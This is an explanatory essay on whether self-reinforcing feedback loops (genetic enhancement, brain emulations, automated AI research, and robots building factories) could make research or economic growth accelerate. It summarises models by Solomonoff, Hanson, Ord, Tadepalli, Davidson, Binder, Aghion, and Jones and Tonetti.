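Average IQ scores in developed countries rose by about 3 points a decade over at least the twentieth century, according to *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026). Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) puts the total between 1909 and 2013 at about 30 points. Iodine may account for about a decade's worth of the rise. The usual explanations are better nutrition, medical care and schooling.

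The rise of 30 points may mainly reflect people getting better at the kinds of puzzle in the tests. Taken literally, it means that the average person in 1909 would score about 70 today, near the usual threshold for intellectual disability, which is hard to believe of the generation that built the first aircraft and cars.

Psychologists investigate this with a quantity called *g*, or general ability, which they infer from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If *g* has risen, scores should have improved most on the subtests that depend on it most. Giangrande and colleagues checked this in 1,187 twins from the Louisville area who were tested at ages 7 to 15 between 1957 and 1999. The pattern did not fit exactly, because scores on the practical and visual subtests rose by more than a rise in *g* would explain, and verbal scores rose by less.

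*Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on every ability tested rose in Austria between 2005 and 2018. The share of variation in scores that a single general factor could explain fell from 90.8 to 89.2 per cent, a change small enough that it could be due to chance. Some researchers conclude from such results that the gains don't reflect a rise in intelligence. Others reply that better living conditions allow people to specialise, so we should expect uneven gains even if intelligence has risen.

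The rise has also slowed or reversed in several countries, including Norway and the United States. Andrzejewski and colleagues consider it plausible that further improvements in nutrition, schooling and medicine now do little to raise test scores, though they find the declines harder to explain.

If the gains do not reflect higher intelligence, they are not evidence about the effect of better designers. If they do, richer societies raised more intelligent people, whose research made those societies richer still. Despite this feedback loop, American output per person kept growing at close to 2 per cent a year. Greater intelligence may have kept growth from slowing as ideas got harder to find, but it did not make growth accelerate.

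### Choosing among embryos

Genetic selection could raise the intellectual potential that better nutrition helps people to reach. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body, and a genetic test could help parents to choose the embryo likely to become the most intelligent child. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points on average, compared with choosing at random.

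They assumed that the relevant genetic differences between one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the gain of 11.5 points. The best of a hundred is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so ten times as many embryos would add only about 7 more points.

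The estimate also requires a test that captures all of those differences. A later analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the upper limit for the best of ten embryos at 9 points with the genetic methods of 2016–2017. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, although large effects could build up over several generations.

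### One turn every 25 years

In 2008 a reader asked Yudkowsky whether people who changed the genes that build their brains would count as the same kind of recursion as an AI rewriting itself. He replied that the returns would be slow, because nobody understood how genes shape the brain and children take eighteen years to grow up. He thought a generation with an average IQ of 140 would transform society almost inconceivably, but that this would not be an intelligence explosion.

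Some arithmetic supports both parts of his answer. About one person in 260 now scores above 140. If half the population did, there would be about 130 times as many such people. If they did all the research, the amount of research would also increase 130-fold, or by seven doublings. If r is one third, as Charles Jones estimates for the American economy, productivity would eventually double a little more than twice, reaching about five times its current level. It could rise further if people that able made discoveries that no number of today's researchers could make. But raising half the population above 140 by choosing the best of ten embryos would take four generations, or about a century, even if every couple used IVF and the gain never shrank.

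Suppose, very generously, that each generation is better both at research and at improving the next generation. The first enhanced generation is twice as productive as its parents, the second is three times as productive as the first, and so on. A generation takes 25 years, and each replaces the whole research workforce at once.

| Years from the start | Gain over the previous generation | Research capacity (start = 1) | Average growth per year |
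|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 times | 2 | 2.8% |
| 50 | 3 times | 6 | 4.5% |
| 75 | 4 times | 24 | 5.7% |
| 100 | 5 times | 120 | 6.7% |

This acceleration sustains itself and, if it continues, will outpace any exponential, although the fixed generation time means it can't reach infinity at a finite date. But it starts slowly. Ordinary research spending increased the chip industry's research effort by about 7 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014. The enhanced researchers would not match that pace until the fifth generation, and in practice they would take longer, because researchers work for forty years and a new generation replaces them only gradually.

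A proposed technique called iterated embryo selection would speed up part of this. Laboratories would grow eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos, combine them into new embryos and select again. EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* describes how this could fit several generations of selection into a fraction of one childhood, though deriving the eggs and sperm remains the main technical obstacle. A laboratory might achieve a century's worth of selection before the first child was born, but it would still have to wait a couple of decades for that child to become a scientist who could improve the method.

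### Brain–computer interfaces

An implant could avoid that wait, because surgeons could put it into engineers who are already at work. Such an implant was Yudkowsky's first example of a closed loop in 2007, but today's devices mostly read signals from the parts of the brain that control movement, so that paralysed people can move a cursor or speak through a computer. In *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2023), Francis Willett and colleagues turned a paralysed woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put its first device into a person in January 2024, and the recipient used it to play chess on a screen.

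This is a remarkable gain for people who have lost the ability to move or speak, but a healthy engineer can already do the same job faster by hand or voice. To close Yudkowsky's loop, an interface would have to improve the engineer's thinking, and neuroscientists know far less about how the brain forms an idea than about how it moves a hand.

Even a device that did this would need time for design, safety trials and surgery. If each new model took ten years and doubled its users' research ability, that ability would grow by about 7 per cent a year, roughly the rate at which the chip industry expanded its research. A much shorter cycle would probably depend on improving the software outside the skull, which engineers can change without an operation. As that software took over more of the thinking, the loop would depend less on the human brain.

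## Digital workers no smarter than people

Software that could do all of an engineer's thinking could work without the engineer. A company could copy it in minutes, and each copy would run faster on better computers. Suppose such software matched human researchers at everything they do but never surpassed the best of them. It would only become cheaper, faster and more numerous. The result would resemble Kremer's population loop without the slow work of raising children, and people disagree about whether to call it an intelligence explosion.

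### Hanson's emulated workers

In "Emulations Go Foom", a post from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson imagined engineers learning to scan a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. Such a copy, called an emulation, would think like the scanned person and be no smarter.

The scenario depends mostly on cost. An emulation that costs more than a human wage is worth little, while exclusive rights to one that costs less than most wages would be worth trillions of dollars. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once they could buy a 1 per cent chance of success for less than a billion dollars. The first group to succeed would look for ways to simplify the emulation while keeping it sane. He thought this would quickly cut the cost of emulations by several factors of ten, after which further savings would be hard to find.

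Owners would put their fastest emulations to work on urgent projects, including better emulation software and better chips, so emulations would help produce more and faster emulations. But Hanson did not expect one laboratory to get far ahead of the others. The leader would probably be no more than about a year ahead, its discoveries would leak, and it would still need suppliers, customers and regulators. The gains would spread until the whole world economy sped up. The economy would then settle into a new, faster growth rate, as Hanson believes it did after farming and industry. After a few years at that rate, it might enter an even faster phase or reach the ultimate limits to growth.

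Yudkowsky replied that emulations were only people in silicon instead of carbon, and that the scenario was "just more of the same but faster". He also called it nonrecursive, which is hard to reconcile with emulations designing the chips and software that the next emulations will run on. Total design capacity grows with every round, even if no individual designer improves.

Hanson's steady growth rate is also open to question. He explains it by saying that researchers find the easy improvements first. But harder problems would slow growth while a growing workforce would speed it up, so the rate would stay constant only if the two effects cancelled exactly. In this post he relies mainly on the precedent of earlier transitions.

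### Solomonoff's computer scientists

Ray Solomonoff had studied a similar loop two decades earlier. In the speed explosion that Ord and Chalmers credit to him, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, and the whole series lasts 4 years (2 + 1 + ½ + …). Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used a slightly different model, in which the machines become more numerous instead of faster. It has two equations:

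dc/dt = Rx

dx/dt = acx

- c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together. It starts at 1, when all its members are human.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1.
- R is yearly spending on machine researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.
- a is a constant, about 0.173, chosen so that the human community alone would double x every four years.

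The first equation means that money buys more machine researchers as computing gets cheaper. Under the second, computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers. When machines match the humans in number, the doubling time falls from four years to two. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, its growth exponent is 2, as for population in Kremer's model. The community becomes infinite after about 4.5 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21 years if R is 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much delays the explosion by only about 17 years, because human researchers keep making computers cheaper in the meantime.

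Solomonoff guessed that 10,000 machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost 100 million dollars by about 2025. If people then spent 10 million dollars a year on them, R would be 0.1. He conceded that infinity was "a bit high" but thought a hundredfold increase within those 11 years was very likely. He compared this to a century of discoveries, from relativity and aeroplanes to lasers and digital computers, arriving in a single year.

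Like Kremer, Solomonoff left out duplicated work and diminishing returns (λ = 1 and β = 0). If both are included, the exponent changes from 2 to (1+λ)/(1+β). This is above 1 only if λ is larger than β, the same condition as in Jones's equation when software supplies its own researchers. The chip industry would have met this condition easily, with β at about 0.2 if λ is 1. But that figure comes from an industry that could also keep increasing its spending on factories.

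### Efficiency in place of intelligence

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of model to the whole economy. In the extended model, progress in one kind of research makes other kinds more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years.

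Like Hanson, Davidson and his co-authors expect much of the feedback to come from the wider economy. Hanson expects growth to settle at a new steady rate, but their simulation produces runaway growth because the feedback is strong enough to keep overcoming diminishing returns.

In this model, the level of AI technology, A, represents the efficiency of AI that can already do research as well as a person, not its intelligence. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and says that researchers have yet to model an actual intelligence explosion.

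He treats the labour model as a rough lower bound on the speed of progress, but that is sound only if the rest of the model is right. If experiments or factories slow the work more than they do in the model, real progress could be slower than that bound.

Efficiency could also keep rising without making AI more intelligent. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not make today's methods succeed where nobody has a clear way to score the answers. Cunningham and colleagues note that efficiency could accelerate while capabilities did not, for instance if the models' abilities had a fixed limit.

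### More workers or faster ones

Doubling a laboratory's staff usually less than doubles its progress, which is why Jones's equation includes λ. But if everyone in the laboratory works twice as fast, they do two years' research in one, including any work they duplicate. The table compares three ways to increase research work a hundredfold, assuming that experiments speed up along with the researchers.

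| Change | Progress if λ = 1 | Progress if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as many researchers | 100 times faster | 10 times faster |
| 10 times as many, each 10 times as fast | 100 times faster | About 32 times faster |
| The same number, each 100 times as fast | 100 times faster | 100 times faster |

Progress can speed up or slow down depending on whether efficiency gains are used to make researchers faster or to add more of them. In the earlier example, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.8, the growth exponent p was 0.7 when every gain went into more researchers, so growth slowed. If the gains made the same researchers faster instead, p would be 2 − β, or 1.2, and growth would speed up.

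Digital workers that think faster would often still have to wait just as long for experimental results. More efficient software may also let a company run more copies of a worker without making any one copy much faster.

Copies have some advantages over an equal number of new recruits. Solomonoff noted that training the first very intelligent machine would cost a lot but training the next would cost little, because engineers could transfer its memory. They could therefore copy a skill that one digital researcher learned to all the others. Shulman, commenting on Hanson's post, added that copies of one person would begin with the same aims and so might cooperate unusually well. Hanson doubted this, replying that twins fight. Copies also have a disadvantage that neither of them discussed in that exchange. Copies of one researcher are likely to have the same ideas and overlook the same mistakes,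 so they may duplicate more work than an equal number of different people would.

Nobody has measured λ for a workforce close to a million researchers. An EA Forum post, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warns that Jones's equation is likely to mislead far outside the conditions in which people have observed research. Its rough calculation suggests that limited computing power for experiments would cut the returns to AI research by about two-thirds, which would put r below 1.

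### How short the loop can get

Faster workers can also shorten the generation time. Ord treats improvement as a series of separate steps. Let Tₙ be the time that step n takes and let ΔAₙ be the amount it adds to A. Ord proves that A becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- the times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up without limit

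A loop cannot make up for missing one condition by exceeding the other, however far it does so. In one of Ord's examples, step n takes 1/n of a year, and each step multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. If A starts at 1, it goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then a number with 620 digits within 25 months. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date, and A never becomes infinite.

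In the other example, step n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which shrinks only slightly faster, and adds just 1/n to A. The steps take about 100.6 years in total. After a hundred years A has risen by only about 516, but it passes every finite number in the remaining seven months. The tiny change in how fast the steps shorten matters more than the enormous difference in how much each step adds to A.

The roboticist Hans Moravec came to a similar conclusion when he developed Solomonoff's idea. If the second generation of computers is twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast and so on, design times shrink too slowly for speed to reach infinity in a finite time. If the second is instead four times as fast, the third nine times and so on, the design times add up to a finite total, which is about 3.3 years if the first generation takes two years.

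Real generation times probably have a lower limit. Ord estimates that an AI could redesign the software around a model in seconds, but improving how developers train the model takes months. The quick redesigns cover only a small part of the work, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon unless the slower parts change.

Suppose each round of improvement takes at least a month, and an AI system improves once a month, by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on. After a year it would be about 310 times as capable. It would eventually overtake any exponential growth curve, but its capability would remain finite at every date.

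Ord thinks it plausible that each round would instead produce about the same percentage gain. Growth would then speed up as the rounds got shorter, become exponential at a much faster rate once they could get no shorter, and eventually level off at some ceiling. This is close to what Hanson predicted, and it explains his steady rate better than the loss of easy improvements does.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle limits progress when research is very fast. It finds, too, that sharing improvements can make the AI industry as a whole self-amplifying even when no single company is. This second finding fits Hanson's economy, in which discoveries leak, better than it fits the idea of one machine improving itself.

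Progress that speeds up and then holds steady at the faster rate could still be very disruptive. If AI sped up progress tenfold and it never accelerated again, a decade's worth of change would happen every year.

### What numbers cannot buy

In some research, adding people may not make up for a lack of ability, just as a hundred people who can each jump a metre and a half cannot together clear a two-metre bar. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Jones's equation adds up all research labour as if it were interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, a conclusion Tadepalli finds implausible.

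Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Capability is the share that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work a given amount of computing power can do. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the number of automated researchers does not grow.

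How much the tasks left to people limit research depends on how far other work can substitute for them. Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and has unlimited computing power. If research needs every task in a fixed proportion, total research can be at most ten times what people could do alone. With the degree of substitution in Tadepalli's main estimate, the limit is about 370 times that amount.

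Tadepalli estimates the two rates from recent AI progress, measuring each as a return to research effort, which has to be above 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, both very uncertain. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulated combinations of plausible inputs, though Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the combinations. On these estimates, the number of automated researchers is more likely to limit progress than the range of things they can do.

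This does not settle how valuable someone like Radford is. Tadepalli counts better work on the same task as greater efficiency, so a large amount of adequate work on a task can still replace a small amount of outstanding work on it. The capability estimate also relies on how long tasks take skilled people, but a month-long task may need patience more than rare insight, and someone may have an idea that changes a field in an afternoon.

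Solomonoff thought that putting more computing power into one mind could improve the quality of its thinking. In an afterthought to the 1985 essay, he wrote that it is better to have two experts in the same head than two in the same room. Scientists can share their ideas only through speech and writing, while the parts of one large machine could exchange everything in full detail. He therefore believed that a machine with n times the processing capacity would do much more than n times as much science. He gave no measurements for this. But if he was right, a company would do better to use its chips for a few large minds than for many copies of an ordinary one, and a model based only on the number of copies would underestimate progress.

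### From more minds to better ones

Whether a labour explosion counts as an intelligence explosion depends partly on the definition. Muehlhauser and Salamon require systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole", and enough fast copies of able people might meet that test. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the mechanism as a growing research workforce of AI systems that get both better and faster. Yudkowsky's stricter definition excludes an economy of copied workers, but only if nobody in it is smarter than the smartest existing human or able to invent someone who is.

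The second part of that condition would be hard to keep. Under a rule that no machine may be smarter than people, a company could still copy its best researcher a million times, making its average employee as good as its best one used to be. Shulman asked Hanson to imagine emulations of someone like the mathematician John von Neumann spending a century studying AI in eight hours of ordinary time, then splitting into a million copies, each running a thousand times faster than a person. He asked whether they could really fail to build a superhuman AI within a month.

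In that month they would do about 83 million years of work. If λ were 0.5, a million copies would achieve only as much as a thousand researchers who never duplicated each other's work, but they would still make about 83,000 years of progress at one person's pace. They could also run experiments on emulated minds without waiting for a factory or for a child to grow up.

Yudkowsky also argued that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would know enough to make it smarter. This does not quite follow, because knowing what a mind can do without is easier than knowing how to improve it. Hanson pointed out that the first emulations would probably simulate far more of the brain's detail than thinking requires. Engineers might find out by trial and error what they could leave out.

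Hanson expected better designs for minds to be very hard to find, though he allowed that such a rich society might find them. But researchers who think a thousand times faster than people would need only six months to solve a problem that would take human researchers five centuries, as long as their experiments kept up with their thinking.

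## Factories and robots that build more of themselves

Every copy of a digital worker needs a computer, and computers depend on chip factories, power stations and mines, which take physical work to build. If AI systems could also do that work by controlling robots, industry could grow very fast even if no AI ever became smarter than a person.

Nineteenth-century factories could build more machines but not more workers to run them. A mill owner who bought more looms without hiring more weavers got little extra cloth, and each additional loom added less than the one before.

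Suppose output is proportional to the number of machines to the power of one third, multiplied by the number of workers to the power of two thirds, which is roughly what economists assume for modern economies. With a fixed workforce, it takes eight times as many machines to double output. If the workers are robots, factories can double the number of both machines and workers, which doubles output.

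| Machines (start = 1) | Output with a fixed workforce | Output if factories also build the workers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 1,024 | About 10 | 1,024 |

Suppose that 1,000 robots, together with the mines, power stations and machines they need, can build a copy of the entire set in a year. If the copies do the same, there will be 32,000 robots after five years and about a million after ten. If the owners use half of the output for houses, food and other things people want, doubling will take about two years, so there will be 32,000 robots after ten years. The supply of houses and food will also double every two years.

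The robots in this example never improve, so the growth exponent p is exactly 1. Switching to robot labour greatly raises the growth rate once, after which the rate stays constant. That could easily count as transformative AI, but for growth to keep accelerating, the robots would have to get better or cheaper.

Hanson thinks this kind of growth is more likely than an intelligence explosion to cause the next great economic change. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he wrote that factories can double their physical capital in a few weeks or months, but that more capital is useless without workers, so economies have to grow mainly through innovation. He thought the economy might double every month or so if there were substitutes for almost all workers. He also warned that feedback loops are easy to imagine. For example, denser cities produce more inventions,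 and some inventions make denser cities possible. Almost none of these loops changes the growth rate of the world economy, so he wanted strong evidence before accepting that a loop through intelligence would.

Hanson expected manufactured labour to come before an intelligence explosion if the explosion has to wait for machines as smart as people. But such machines could start AI research as soon as they existed, while most of the robots needed for manufactured labour would still have to be built.

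### Three stages of an industrial explosion

The research organisation Forethought calls rapid growth of this kind an industrial explosion. Its rough research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the explosion into three stages.

In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive, that better-run firms would triple output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. They round the total to a tenfold increase. That total looks optimistic, because twice as many workers would have to share the same machines. Under the rule in the first example, doubling the workforce alone raises output by only about 59 per cent.

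Robots replace the human workers in the second stage. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the robots and their factories would take to double:

- **From the value of factories.** In 2022, American manufacturers produced goods worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment, after subtracting the cost of materials. If they had produced only more buildings and equipment, their capital would have doubled in about two years. AI control might make it two to four times as productive, which cuts the doubling time to a year or less.
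- **From the price of a robot.** A humanoid robot that costs 100,000 dollars, works day and night and matches the best workers could do the work of six average American labourers, who would earn 240,000 dollars a year between them. It would pay for itself in five months. New factories, and the extra cost of building them quickly, raise the doubling time to between one and two years. Free AI labour in place of paid engineers and managers brings it back to about one.

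Both estimates assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things at the scale of atoms. Smaller things can generally copy themselves faster. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the fastest machines might also double in days or weeks. This is the most speculative part of the forecast. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can reproduce that fast, but they don't have to make steel or computer chips.

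How much growth speeds up between these stages depends on how fast robots get cheaper. In many industries, costs fall by a steady percentage each time production doubles. Based on data about these declines, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings of robots needed to double their growth rate | Growth exponent p | Time until there are about 1,000 times as many | Time for the next doubling |
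|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 9 hours |
| 3 | 1.33 | 4.4 years | 5 weeks |
| 5 | 1.2 | 5.8 years | 3 months |

Growth is faster than exponential in every row, although nobody has become more intelligent. The 9 hours in the first row is unrealistic because a new factory takes time to build, however cheap robots become. Growth would settle at an exponential rate once that delay could get no shorter, according to Ord's argument about generation times.

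Robot production is still far from this. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, production doubles about every three years on average across all types of robot. A shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move slowly and accurately, would limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times today's output.

### What every industry buys from every other

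The price of a robot is a poor guide to how fast a whole economy can copy itself, because the robot also needs electricity, ore and machine tools. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), accounted for these needs with US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. These show, for example, how much electricity aluminium smelters use and how much aluminium goes into aircraft. John von Neumann had found a way to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

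Binder found that if robots did all the work, using American production methods from 2017, output could double about once a year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If half of the output goes to people instead of new capacity, the economy doubles every 20 months. He assumes no new technology and no AI smarter than people.

A 30,000-dollar robot that does the job of a worker paid 30 dollars an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work. Even if robots and their chips cost ten times as much, the growth rate would not change significantly, because they are a small part of what the economy has to copy.

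That rate applies to an economy that already has its robots and is devoted to making machinery. Binder estimates that today's economy would take several years to double its total production, partly because the machine tools for making robots are scarce. Electricity output would double in about four years, then double again in the next two. Materials would run short more slowly than one might expect, because mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output, so even much more expensive ores would do little harm.

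### From software to chip factories

AI research also needs some of what these factories make. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops in AI by how much of the physical world they involve. It measures progress by effective computing power, which increases with both better chips and more efficient software.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Room to increase effective computing power |
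|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a new model (about 3 months) | About 50% | 10¹² times |
| Chip technology | Research on chips and chip-making equipment | Refitting factories and making the chips (many months) | About 75% with software | A further 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Building new factories (years) | About 90% with both | A further 10⁵ times, using energy on Earth |

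The percentages are the essay's rough judgements, and they leave out regulation and war. The loop in which robots build factories and more robots is the slowest, but it has the best chance of accelerating because robots can copy a factory that already works, while software researchers have to discover something new each time. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many they can build, which gives steady exponential growth without any discoveries. Even slight improvements in the robots would then be enough to raise the growth rate, unless raw materials became much harder to extract.

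The third row is where the AI feedback loop expands to include industry. Before that, AI systems can design better chips for existing factories to make. To build many more factories, they need robots to mine the materials, construct the buildings and generate the power, and this work would make up most of an industrial explosion. The extra chips from the new factories would then run more AI, which could design better robots.

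80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* notes that the number of AI chips produced already doubles roughly every year. If one year's chips could run 270 million AI workers, the next year's could run about 540 million. People have sustained this growth so far without robots taking over the work, because the chip industry can draw money, workers and electricity from a much larger economy, which an entire economy can't do.

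Forethought describes three ways this might go. In the gradual one, the software and chip-technology loops are too weak to accelerate. Progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up as AI and robots build more chip factories. In the bumpy one, software improves about a thousandfold before slowing down, and industry drives later progress. In the rapid one, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI finds much faster ways to build factories. In the first two, AI far more capable than people arrives only after long delays and much construction.

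### Automating research or ordinary work

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's economic value will come from ordinary jobs, including those in industry, even after AI can do all research.

They estimate that research and development accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American output per hour since 1988. About half came from giving workers more equipment. Better management, experience and the spread of know-how explain much of the rest. They also estimate that 1 per cent more labour raises output by 0.6 per cent, about five times the effect of 1 per cent more research.

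These figures probably understate the contribution of research. Firms bought some of that equipment because research had improved it, but the calculation attributes the gain to the equipment. Erdil and Barnett address part of this objection. They argue that even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, the estimates of Bloom and colleagues imply that 1 per cent more research would raise output by about 0.3 per cent, only half the effect of 1 per cent more labour.

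Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to automate ordinary jobs before research jobs. A medical scientist has to handle tissue samples, run laboratory equipment and direct studies as well as think. They judged that AI could do only 6 of the 14 tasks on an official list for that job by abstract reasoning alone. By the time AI can do the other 8, it should also be able to do a great many other jobs.

A reply on the EA Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, points out that AI researchers are a different case because AI companies know this job best, have detailed records of how their own staff do it, and pay them so much that even expensive AI would be worth using. Few regulations apply to the work. One excellent idea can also make up for a researcher's many bad ones, which isn't true of a surgeon's operations. These are good reasons to expect AI research to be automated before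 medical research, though they don't show which would add more to the economy.

Some people expect explosive growth but reject the idea of an intelligence explosion. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu call an intelligence explosion implausible but expect the economy to double every year or two.

### When automation makes growth explosive

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones work out how different kinds of automation would affect growth. They distinguish a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date.

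Type I can happen when machines do all the work of producing goods. Output is then AK, where K is the amount of capital, including robots, and A is how much each unit of capital produces in a year. If people invest a share s of output and A grows at the rate g, output grows at the rate

g + sA

Suppose people invest 20 per cent of output, capital doesn't wear out, and a dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year. If this productivity, A, improves by 2 per cent a year, output at first grows by 12 per cent a year. After 35 years A has doubled, and output grows by 22 per cent a year. In the model, the growth rate keeps rising without limit, but slowly. If A stops improving, growth stays constant, as in Binder's calculation.

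Type II can happen when machines do all the research. In the simplest version, people still produce the goods, but capital takes the place of researchers in Jones's equation:

dA/dt = KA^(1−β)

Growth explodes in this version if β is below 1. Charles Jones's figure for the American economy is about 3, so automating research alone would lead to a slowdown. If machines also produce all the goods, the same equations lead to an explosion even with β at 3. Capital then grows at least exponentially, and each doubling of it doubles the research workforce, which is enough to keep overcoming the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

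As Aghion and colleagues observe, growth can explode "without relying on an intelligence explosion per se". An intelligence explosion could also occur without explosive growth, because if physical tasks are essential, a superintelligent machine might add little to output until it found better ways to do them.

As in Tadepalli's model of research, much depends on how easily one kind of work can substitute for another. If substitution is fairly easy and new ideas raise output strongly, automating half the tasks in production and half in research can be enough for a Type II explosion. If substitution is hard, a single essential task that people still have to do can prevent one. The paper connects this to Baumol's cost disease, in which goods that become easy to produce get cheap and shrink as a share of the economy, while work whose productivity grows slowly takes up a growing share.

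### Tasks that hold back the rest

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both economists at Stanford, have tried to put numbers on this problem. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call bottleneck tasks weak links. If perfect machines take over tasks that make up a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily some tasks can make up for others. They set it at 0.3. Suppose machines could do half of all paid work, worth about a third of the economy, in unlimited quantities and at no cost. Output would rise by less than 20 per cent. With σ at 0.75, it would more than triple.

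That calculation leaves displaced workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output in the same model would rise by nearly half. Binder makes a similar point about his own forecast. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

To see how growth might change over time, Jones and Tonetti built a model in which machines gradually take over both production and research. It has two versions:

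- **AI continues the past.** Machines improve as fast as they have across American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075.
- **Every machine improves like a computer.** Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and nears 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

If 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth in either version eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work.

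The numbers are preliminary. For the historical part, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks American industries had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, machines may have improved hardly any faster than people did, which would undermine the first version.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) criticises the model's structure. In the model, research improves all tasks together, whereas real companies would have strong reasons to concentrate on whatever was holding them back. The model also omits digital workers, whose numbers could grow through investment and relieve the shortage of human labour. The objections are reasonable, but Coey doesn't offer an alternative forecast.

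*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) adds that weak links could delay the benefits of AI without delaying the dangers, because an economy needs nearly all its links to work and an attacker has to break only one. For example, AI that was superhuman only at software could still help someone hack the financial system.

### Speed, visibility and power

An industrial explosion would probably start more slowly than a software-driven intelligence explosion. Developers can train a new model in about three months and run many copies as soon as it is ready. A robot company would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design. But an industrial explosion could last longer, because it would keep adding energy and chips, which a software-driven explosion would eventually run short of.

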